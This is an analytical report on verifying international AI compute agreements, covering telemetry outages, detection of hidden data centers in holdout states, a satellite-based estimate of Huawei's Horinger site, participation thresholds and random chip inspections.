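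Daley proposes what he calls filterability: monitors should be able to learn whether a site complied without learning anything else about it, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He wants the agreement's technical body to specify what each mechanism could reveal, then test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines several sources. War on the Rocks reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers filterability unproven across a whole regime against a hostile state.

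Without it, he expects a feedback loop. A state that fears spying sends less data, which leaves the others less certain that it is complying. They demand more access, and the state's fear grows. Better analysis can make this worse, because monitors can infer more from the same readings.

### How suspicious is a silent site?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Treating silence as proof of a violation would often raise one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 monitored sites are cheating and always go silent, while faults silence 5% of the 980 honest sites, or 49. Then 20 of the 69 silent sites are cheating, or about 29%.

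That is much higher than 2%, and high enough to justify an investigation. But a monitor that accused every site that withheld data would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

A second source of evidence helps only if it can distinguish a cheater from an honest site with a fault. Satellite evidence of heavy power use may not do this, because an honest operator with a broken sensor normally keeps its chips running. An independent backup channel is more informative. The table assumes that heavy power use shows up at 95% of cheating sites and 90% of honest sites that have stopped reporting, and that cheaters also block the backup.

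| What the monitor knows | Cheating sites | Honest sites | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main telemetry is silent | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| A satellite also shows heavy power use | 19 | 44.1 | 30% |
| The backup is also silent; it fails in 10% of honest cases | 20 | 4.9 | 80% |
| The backup is also silent; it fails in 50% of honest cases | 20 | 24.5 | 45% |

The last two rows differ because the backup in the last row often fails together with the main channel, for example when both use the same cable or power supply. Such a backup adds much less information than its designers might expect.

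Silence is also stronger evidence of cheating when equipment is reliable. If faults silenced only 1% of honest sites, a silent site would have a 67% chance of being a cheater, even without a backup. But if half the cheaters sent convincing false data instead of going silent, the original 29% chance would fall to 17%, and monitors who looked only for silence would miss ten cheating sites.

These calculations treat each site separately, which is a mistake when several fail together. Suppose each of seven stations has a 5% chance of being down and the faults are unrelated. The chance that at least five are down at once is about 6 in a million. The 5% is invented, but Pollack reports that the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five of the Russian stations were extraordinarily unlikely to stop sending data independently within days of each other.

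That result is stronger evidence against coincidence than for concealment, because one network failure could silence every station that depends on the network. If such a failure had even a 1% chance of happening, it would be a far better explanation than five unrelated faults. Monitors then have to work out whether the stations stopped because of a shared fault or because someone ordered them to. The Russian stations were in both European Russia and Siberia, and they stopped in two groups three days apart. That suggests something other than the failure of a single link, though Russia could have had more than one fault.

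When a data center's telemetry stops, monitors could also check whether its ordinary customers lost their connection, because a damaged cable should interrupt commercial traffic too. If only the telemetry stopped, and this happened at many sites under one government, monitors should assess the government's conduct as a whole rather than treat each site as a separate case.

### Chip reporting today

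Nobody has yet run compute telemetry on an international scale, so there is no measured fault rate for such a calculation. If passed, the Chip Security Act would be the closest thing to it in US law. The bill directs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with overwhelming support and the Senate's annual defense bill included a companion version, according to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq, but neither step made it law.

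The bill would create some of the same problems on a smaller scale. If an exported chip stopped reporting its location, US officials would have to decide whether it had failed, its owner had switched it off or a smuggler had it. The requirement would also be American rather than reciprocal, so foreign governments' reactions to it might be a poor guide to how they would treat telemetry under a treaty.

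Some information may be missing because nobody collected it. The advisory notes that data centers that only house their tenants' servers may have assumed that US export controls did not concern them. It recommends that they find out which AI chips they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. An honest operator without those records could not answer a monitor's questions and would look much like one that refused to. The American chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 went further than the advisory by including strict security and reporting requirements for selected users.

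### Rules for silence

Iran and Russia could both argue that they had no duty to send data. A compute agreement would need to make sending data a binding duty from the day monitoring starts, even if other parts of the agreement take effect later.

Each site could have a backup link that shares as little equipment as possible with the main one, along with secure local storage. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected processor, attached to an AI chip, that saves snapshots of the chip's memory. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and that monitors could add it to existing chips. If the snapshots survived an outage, monitors would receive the data late instead of losing it. But memory snapshots contain the secrets that states want to protect, and the host government could block both links or seize the storage.

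A fixed deadline for restoring data would be too strict for small sites and too lenient for large ones. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while 100,000 chips need 29 days and a million need three. The deadline should therefore get shorter as the site gets larger. It should also apply to the total time without data, not to each outage separately, because a site with 100,000 chips that sent no data for two days a week would accumulate 29 days in under 15 weeks. For a million-chip site, however, a three-day limit might catch many honest operators waiting for a spare part, and a longer one would give a violator time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

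Inspectors could automatically visit any site that missed its deadline, much as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose for anomalies. They could check the claimed fault, count the chips and stay until telemetry resumed, but they could not see what the site had run before they arrived. In the example above, 49 of their 69 visits would be to honest sites, and each visit could expose secrets. A rival might sabotage telemetry to get inspectors into a building. Iraq's behavior suggests that the states most afraid of espionage would refuse entry whether or not they were cheating.

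**Technical limits during an outage.** Scher and Thiergart also propose restricting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but have only a slow link to everything else. That link is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to exchange training updates efficiently. A site could switch to this mode whenever its telemetry stopped, which would let it keep serving customers but make little progress on a large training run. If a sensor fault triggered the switch, the operator would object that it had halted permitted training. More efficient distributed training would also weaken the limit over time.

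The agreement could adopt a **presumption of breach**, treating unexplained silence as a violation unless the state proves otherwise. This would remove the benefit of stalling. Most US export controls are a partial domestic parallel because they impose strict liability, so a company can face a civil penalty without knowing that it broke the rules. But a government can impose such terms on companies more easily than on another government, which may leave the agreement. With the numbers above, the presumption would also be wrong 71% of the time.

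When a site stops reporting, presuming that its chips worked at full capacity on one undeclared run seems more defensible than presuming that its operator meant to break the rules. Monitors would add those chip-hours to the site's unexplained total. A small site with a brief fault would stay far below the threshold and face no penalty, while a very large site would approach it within days. The operator could reduce the total by supplying stored data or letting a verifier re-run its work.

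If the total kept rising, the parties could turn to Daley's proposals for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. Speed matters because a monitoring regime gives no warning if it confirms a violation only after someone has trained and copied the model. The parties would still have to choose how many unexplained chip-hours to tolerate, and a state with very large data centers would benefit from a generous limit.

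## What can outsiders learn about data centers in a state that refuses monitoring?

In a holdout state, monitors have to find data centers and estimate their chip counts from outside, whereas they already know how many chips a participant's site has if it stops reporting. They can probably find very large data centers and estimate their chip counts, but they are much less likely to find small or hidden ones. Outside evidence rarely shows what a data center of any size is computing.

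### Methods that need no consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists five methods that work without the suspected state's approval: satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. A holdout can block four of them, because three rely on equipment in or near the chips and one relies on interviews with staff. The other two are whistleblower programs and national intelligence, and they say it is unclear how effective either is. They treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

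| Method | What it measures | Small site | Shared site | Concealed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Resembles other commercial buildings | Shows total capacity, not each tenant's part | Host builds underground or releases heat into water |
| Power monitoring | Electricity reaching a site | Hard to pick out among other users | Shows total use only | Host puts the site in a power plant or generates power off the grid |
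| Supplier and customs records | Chips and equipment sold or imported | A small order attracts little notice | Name the buyer, not the tenants | Host uses older chips or makes its own |
| Financial records | Large payments for hardware | Payments may be too small to flag | May reveal rental payments | Buyer uses shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Fewer people could talk | Staff may not know what tenants run | Host keeps the team small and secretive |
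| Intelligence services | Communications, files and human sources | May not seem worth the effort | May identify a tenant | Depends on what access they can get |

The chips in a large data center produce so much heat that it needs massive chillers, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives as a key reason outsiders can find these sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling units outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. A factory might have one of these, but all three together usually indicate a data center. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips without visible cooling fans, the most obvious sign, though that design should become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

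Analysts also need to know where to look. Epoch AI learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, searched satellite images of one county for cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts would have fewer such leads in a holdout with no free press or public building permits. Drones with thermal cameras could help, but they need access to the host's airspace. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists airspace access as a separate requirement, along with cooperation from utilities.

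Small sites can still matter. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 11 megawatts with modern Nvidia chips, or about 21 with less efficient Huawei chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the world has about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, so many lawful sites would be similar in size to such a cluster. Epoch AI says it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, but 100 megawatts can run roughly 50,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months.

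Power records could reveal some sites that satellites miss. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* says that FLOP estimates based on power use may reveal only large violations. The monitor would also need either its own sensors on the grid or a spy with access to grid data.

A host could avoid using the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a large AI data center. They also report that the performance per watt of chips grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, a cluster built three years from now would need about a quarter as much electricity for the same computing power, so a site just large enough to break a fixed FLOP limit would become harder to notice.

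Customs records can show surplus chip imports but not where the chips went, as with the smuggled Nvidia chips. They also don't cover chips the state makes itself. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from production instead. Of 20.2 million chips produced, analysts can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and they could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million untraced chips, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

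The limit is loose, since a million chips like the H100 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. The paper says that concealing even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that monitors could not completely rule it out.

Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led US investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. This works best when the payment passes through banks in a participating state. A holdout that buys domestically made chips from a local company may leave no record at those banks.

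Whistleblowers may know a building's purpose as well as its location. The same paper uses the US securities regulator's whistleblower program as its model, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. That program paid three people a total of $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. A whistleblower in a holdout state would face much greater danger and might have to leave the country before speaking.

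Projects that involve more people are also more likely to be exposed. If each worker independently had a 1% chance of talking, a project with 200 workers would have an 87% chance of exposure, while one with 20 would have an 18% chance. The real chance could be lower in both cases, because a government can select the whole team for loyalty and watch them closely.

Intelligence services can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the services target AI developers and chip producers as well as data centers. Apart from whistleblowing, espionage may be the only outside method that could reveal what the chips are computing. But Baker and colleagues point out that third parties cannot easily verify the results. A government that accuses a rival may have to choose between exposing its source and asking other states to trust it.

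### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Huawei's data center in Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a large site from a distance. Because Huawei had announced the data center, the case tests how well outsiders can measure a site more than whether they can find one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment can use, excluding cooling.

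Analysts followed the construction in satellite images. Workers began clearing land for three zones in October 2023, and two of the zones later had enough cooling equipment to suggest AI work. The analysts counted a building as operational when it was structurally complete and its cooling fans were turning, which leaves colored traces in the images.

| Date | Main evidence | H100-equivalents | IT power (megawatts) |
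|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 is complete and its fans are turning | 19,000 | 42 |
| March 2026 | Vapor rises from Building 1, while a crane still stands over Building 4 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | Building 4's fans are turning and cars are parked outside | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | Building 5's fans are turning | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | A local government notice says Building 2 is complete; servers should take three more months | 104,000 | 216 |
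| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 is under construction, and similar buildings took 18 months to two years | 141,000 | 351 |

To estimate power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment and measures it. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them operating. The capacities of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts) provided a rough check.

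Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks contain servers, which is the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the site. Applying that rate to 286 megawatts gives about 217 megawatts, almost exactly the figure projected for the four buildings together.

The analysts inferred the type of chip from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. Xataka reports their estimate as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's performance, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

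Epoch AI says that 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that means about 120 to 240 megawatts, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if the number of chips scales with power. Anywhere in that range, the site could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in six months but not 10²⁷, so the error would not change a monitor's conclusion about either threshold. With a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the conclusion would depend on where in the range the site's true power falls.

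The factor of 1.4 may understate the error for unfamiliar sites, because the analysts adjusted their model using the same reference data they used to calculate its errors. In one case, they misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of its size.

The estimate also depends on how full the racks are. Horinger would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were full and 53,000 if half were. The choice of chip matters even more. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as their Chinese rivals. With smuggled Nvidia chips, the same 170 megawatts could power about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the cooling towers would look the same from above. Nothing suggests that Huawei has done this, but a holdout with access to better chips could have much more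 computing power than outsiders would estimate from its buildings.

Official figures are difficult to compare with Epoch AI's estimate because the two may count different kinds of operations. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that Horinger's authorities count 146,000 petaflops of computing power used mainly for AI in the whole area, where one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site alone is higher, at 160,000 petaflops, but it counts 8-bit operations, and chips typically perform about half as many of the more precise 16-bit ones. If the officials counted 16-bit operations, the comparable figure for Huawei's site would be about 80,000 petaflops, just over half of the area's total.

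The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite images provide an independent check on permits and company statements. At Horinger, however, analysts also relied on company disclosures, a local government notice and the reported occupancy rate. A more secretive state could withhold all of these. Analysts would then have only the images, and their estimates would have wider margins of error.

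### Finding a building and knowing its use

The Horinger estimate identifies Huawei as the owner of the chips, but not who uses them. Huawei might train its own models there, rent the chips to other companies, or do both. A single tenant with a quarter of Horinger's chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, and from outside this would look the same as a hundred tenants running small jobs.

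Outsiders can tell from turning fans that equipment is producing heat, but not how busy the chips are. ABC Color reports an estimate by Tencent that data centers in China use less than 30% of their graphics processors' capacity on average. At full use, Horinger could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months; at 30%, about 1.5 × 10²⁶. But a national average is weak evidence about one site, and a government could give a priority project all the chips it needed. Local officials also say that more than 80% of the area's computing power serves Beijing, which indicates where the customers are but not what they are doing.

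People familiar with a data center can sometimes tell outsiders what satellite images cannot show, such as how its chips will be used. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026). People familiar with the plan said that the chips were for inference, which means running finished models to answer users, and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train models on them. Outsiders could not confirm this, and DeepSeek could change its plans after installing the chips.

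Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. It says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. The clearest evidence of what the chips are for is a statement by VNET, the company behind the campus, that the site handles work related to training. A holdout running a forbidden project would be unlikely to volunteer such information.

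### How the methods combine

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares combined methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If three methods each have a 30% chance of finding a site and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three always miss the same sites, the combined chance stays at 30%. For example, visual and thermal images could both miss an underground site that releases its heat into a lake.

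Most combinations probably fall between these extremes. Suppose half of all secret sites are well concealed, and each method finds 10% of those and 50% of the rest. Each method still finds 30% of all secret sites on average. Together, the three find 27% of the well-concealed sites and 88% of the others, or 57% overall. The 27% matters more to a monitor, because a government planning a serious violation would presumably conceal it well.

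Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5% of innocent buildings, again independently, about 14% of them will be flagged by at least one of the three, or about 71 out of 500. Requiring two methods to agree would reduce that to about four, but it would also cut the chance of finding a secret site from 66% to 22%.

A violator could also divide the work among several small sites. If monitors had a 20% chance of finding each of five sites, they would have a 67% chance of finding at least one but only a 0.03% chance of finding all five. The one they found might lead them to the others, or it might look like an ordinary data center too small to matter.

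These percentages are illustrative, because no published study appears to have measured how often outside methods find hidden data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends exercises in which one team tries to evade a monitoring regime, but reports no results. The closest available figure is Epoch AI's estimate that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

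That figure is not a detection rate. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritizes large ones, and a public research group has fewer sources than an intelligence agency. Most sites in the database are in the United States, where companies and local governments publish a lot of information. A better test would give analysts satellite images of a region, without news reports or permits, and count how many of its known data centers they found. The test would still not show how well they could find deliberately hidden sites.

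### What past treaties protected

States can photograph a holdout from orbit without permission, but the holdout may try to block the view. Some arms-control treaties restrict such efforts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses that protect national technical means from interference and seven that prohibit concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

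The count may depend on how the database classifies clauses. Article IV of the CTBT, a multilateral treaty, also prohibits parties from interfering with national technical means. Even so, most of the experience with such bans comes from pairs of rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had satellites to protect and could retaliate against interference. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say a multilateral AI treaty with this protection would be novel and useful.

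In the same dataset, 47% of multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution, compared with 5% of bilateral ones. The analysis suggests that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. In a holdout, however, that body would have no inspectors and might depend on intelligence from the holdout's rivals. Commercial satellite images would partly solve this problem, since anyone can buy them and recount the cooling towers. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities.

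A clause against interference or concealment could bind a state that joined the agreement but refused to host monitoring, but not a non-party, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. A non-party could put its next cluster underground, build a roof over its cooling towers or stop publishing building permits without violating the agreement. Other states could still watch, and a large new roof over cooling towers might itself attract their attention.

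## How much participation is enough?

How much participation is enough depends on what the agreement is for. Two rivals that want warning of each other's large training runs mainly need participation from each other and from the countries where they rent chips. Governments that want to prevent such runs everywhere need participation from every state where one actor could gather enough chips, which is nearly every state if the limit on training compute is low.

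### Four purposes

Mutual warning is the purpose that requires the least participation. In the version Daley describes in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would have to start an expensive emergency program because it wrongly suspected the other of having one. Daley thinks this is plausible if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that expects its lead to last would have little reason to give warning.

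Daley's example has only two parties, but he says a real regime would also need help from other states that host chips and cloud services. Chinese companies rent so many chips abroad that a warning system without the host countries could miss a very large run. Most other states could stay out with little effect, since neither rival is asking for warning about them.

Safety rules for leading developers require participation only from the governments that can regulate those developers. Epoch AI names five laboratories at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The US government could impose a rule on all five. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely. China would be the next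 country to add. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a study by IFP, a Washington think tank, that estimates the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind the American ones.

A cap on training runs applies to everyone, so it needs the participation of every state where one actor could complete a banned run before others could react. A full halt needs even wider participation, and MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that it must cover all countries. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

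| Purpose | Who has to take part | Damage from a holdout with a few hundred chips | Damage from a holdout with several hundred thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual warning | The rivals and the states where they rent a lot of compute | Almost none | Serious if one of the rivals can use the chips |
| Safety rules for leading developers | The developers' home states | Almost none | The rules still bind the others, whose models must compete with untested ones |
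| Cap on training runs | Every state where one actor could complete a banned run in time | None under a high cap, but it could defeat a low one | Defeats most caps |
| Full halt | Every state with AI chips or capable researchers | Small training runs and research continue | The holdout may overtake the participants |

### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that agree on a purpose may disagree about how certain they need to be, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in 1963 when they argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Suppose seismologists could not explain 30 events a year, one of them was a secret nuclear test, and inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 10% chance of reaching the test, and seven would have a 23% chance. If a state needed four tests to develop a weapon and conducted them all in the same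 year, the chance of inspecting at least one would be 36% with three inspections and 68% with seven.

Seismologists could supply percentages like these, but they could not say whether a 36% risk would deter a government. That depended on how much it valued the tests and what would happen if it got caught. Fear of spying also gave the Soviet Union a reason to want fewer inspections, even if it had no plans to cheat.

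A compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The governments eventually avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Compute negotiators could similarly set a high training threshold, which would leave smaller runs unrestricted but require fewer participants.

Any participation threshold that governments accept may also be hard to keep. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can point to whatever uncertainty remains and demand more assurance. A regime that both governments considered adequate when they signed could therefore become politically inadequate even if it worked as well as before.

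### How long a forbidden run takes

The danger from unmonitored chips is easier to judge when it is expressed as time. Let T be the size of a training run in FLOP, K the number of chips, r the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and m the utilization, meaning the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Then:

completion time = T / (K × r × m)

A monitoring regime gives useful warning only if governments can detect the run and respond to it in less time than this.

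The calculations below are illustrative. They use m = 0.4 and r = 10¹⁵, where r is the 16-bit speed that Shavit (2023) gives for an H100 in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* They also assume a world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which lies between two figures for around the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives "more than 15 million", while Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were roughly 3% of the total implies about 22 million.

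One percent of 17.1 million chips is 171,000. Together these would perform about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 85 days. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, was about that size. If detection took 120 days from the start of the run and the response took another 60, the developer would have had the finished model for about three months before governments acted.

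The same formula gives the largest pool of unmonitored chips a regime can tolerate. If detection and response take D seconds, the pool must be smaller than T / (r × m × D).

| Size of run | Tolerable pool if detection and response take 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 chips | 320 | 160 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
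| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 480,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |

With a 180-day delay, the limit for the largest run in the table is about 80,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data center had that many in August 2024. Huawei's data center in Horinger is estimated to be about that size today. Few actors outside the United States and China control that many chips, although the 35,000 GB300 chips that Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN may buy would be enough.

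MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for a run of that size is only 160 chips, which would cost about $5 million at the draft's 2025 price for H100s. Universities and medium-sized companies in many countries could afford them, so a cap at that level needs nearly universal participation or much faster detection.

The tolerable pool grows in proportion as detection and response get faster. Cutting the delay from 180 days to 30 makes the pool six times larger, which could matter more than persuading another small state to join. But governments may never detect the run itself in a holdout, because outsiders can rarely tell what chips are computing, so they may have to react to the number of chips instead. The delay could then be counted from when a new data center appears in satellite images, unless the holdout already has idle chips.

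### Why the pool matters more than the percentage

In the 85-day example, the regime monitored 99% of the world's chips but still failed because one actor had the other 1%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise argues that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and that a regime therefore cannot ignore old chips just because new ones will soon outnumber them.

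The percentage also becomes less informative as the stock grows. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, a stock of 17 to 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow to roughly 50 million a year later. One percent of that would be 500,000, enough to complete the same run in 29 days. The tolerable pool of 80,000 would fall from about 0.5% of the world's stock to less than 0.2%.

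In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues give a lower figure of about 20 million for August 2026, but they seem to be counting physical chips, many of which are faster than an H100. They expect about 200 million by the end of 2028. Even if those were no faster than H100s, 1% of them could complete the run in a week.

These examples assume that one actor controls all the unmonitored chips. If 2,500 owners had 200 chips each, the total would still be 500,000, but any one owner would need almost 200 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A regime with 90% coverage could therefore be safer than one with 99%, depending on who owned the rest.

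Scattered ownership is much less reassuring under a low cap. An owner with 200 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 145 days, less than the 180 days governments might need. Smugglers have described orders of about 200 chips. Under such a cap, governments would have to worry about each of the 2,500 owners separately.

A government could also combine scattered chips by ordering their owners to cooperate. If it divided 80,000 chips among eight sites, a 180-day training run would take about 270 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency lost in distributed training. That would give monitors three more months to detect the run, provided they were watching for it.

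China is the most important example of how hard it can be to say what counts as one pool. The IFP study estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million are rented abroad. The 3.6 million or so in China could in theory complete the run in four days. ChinaTalk, which calculated China's total by adding up the work its chips do, estimated that only about 128,000 were in dedicated training clusters in April 2026. Those would need 113 days. Both times are under 180 days, so the uncertainty would not change the conclusion for a regime that takes that long to detect and respond. It would matter a great deal for a regime that could do so in a month.

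### How reliable are these numbers?

Chips calculate faster at lower precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, almost twice the value of r used here. A developer who trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilization could finish in 43 days instead of 85, and the tolerable pool would fall from 80,000 to about 40,000. Idle time has the opposite effect. ChinaTalk assumes that training clusters are in use for about 80% of available hours, which would extend the 85 days to 106.

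The number of chips is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central estimate. It counts chips on delivery, so some may not be installed yet. It leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips, though it says retirements should make little difference while sales are growing so fast.

H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic. Epoch AI has a separate index for running models as agents, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips. On that index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s, and the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold in H100-equivalents. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, and a holdout with the newest chips could do more of that work than its H100-equivalents suggest. However, the index measures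 theoretical performance, and in a test on one real model the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

The formula covers only the final training run. Developers also use compute for experiments and failed attempts, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final runs account for a minority of research compute. If a developer had to use twice as much compute for experiments as for final training, the whole project would take about 254 days on the same 171,000 chips. A regime that needed 180 days to respond might then act in time. But the extra time is unreliable, because the developer could do the experiments earlier, in small pieces below the threshold, or copy methods that others had published.

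### What random inspections can reach

An inspectorate does not have to examine every chip in a participating state. Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample, much as an auditor checks some of a company's transactions. The method works in four steps:

1. At random times, software built into each chip pauses its work and saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The chip also records a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot, which the owner cannot later change without detection.
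2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each fingerprint. The two sides then test whether training from that transcript would really have produced the snapshot.

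A large run uses many chips, and the inspectors need to find only one of them. If a forbidden run used 1% of the registered chips, 230 random inspections would have a 90% chance of including at least one. More generally, the number of inspections needed in a period of D days is:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = H / (a × D × C) × (1 − e^(−fD))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H the training threshold, a the number of operations a chip can perform per day, C the number of registered chips, and f the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first part of q is the smallest share of the chips that could have done the work in the inspection period. The second is the chance that a chip used for the run saved at least one snapshot. This is Shavit's formula for a run that lasts as long as that period, and he finds that a longer run improves the violator's chances very little.

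Shavit uses a 30-day period, one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection. With those values and 50 million registered H100-equivalents, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 630 inspections a month. Eight inspectors could do this at Shavit's rate of 1,000 inspections each per year. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 3,800 inspectors. Shavit's own example, for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP and a stock of 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100, required 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

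The method reliably catches only training runs at least twice the size of the threshold, because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't show that the run later exceeded it. The method also relies on features that many existing chips lack. Because the same chips are also used for other scientific work, Shavit expects that some would have to be exempt until someone finds a reliable way to recognize large training runs.

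Random sampling from a register cannot select an unregistered chip. If a violator used only unregistered chips, the chance of detection would be zero however many registered chips the inspectors examined. If half the violator's chips in the 1% example were unregistered, the 230 inspections would have a 68% chance of detecting the violation instead of 90%. Inspectors could restore the 90% chance by doubling their sample, but only because some of the violator's chips were registered.

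Shavit acknowledges that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs the system can verifiably detect. With the earlier values, 100,000 unregistered chips under one actor's control could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days. Even perfect results from the registered chips could not rule out a forbidden run smaller than that.

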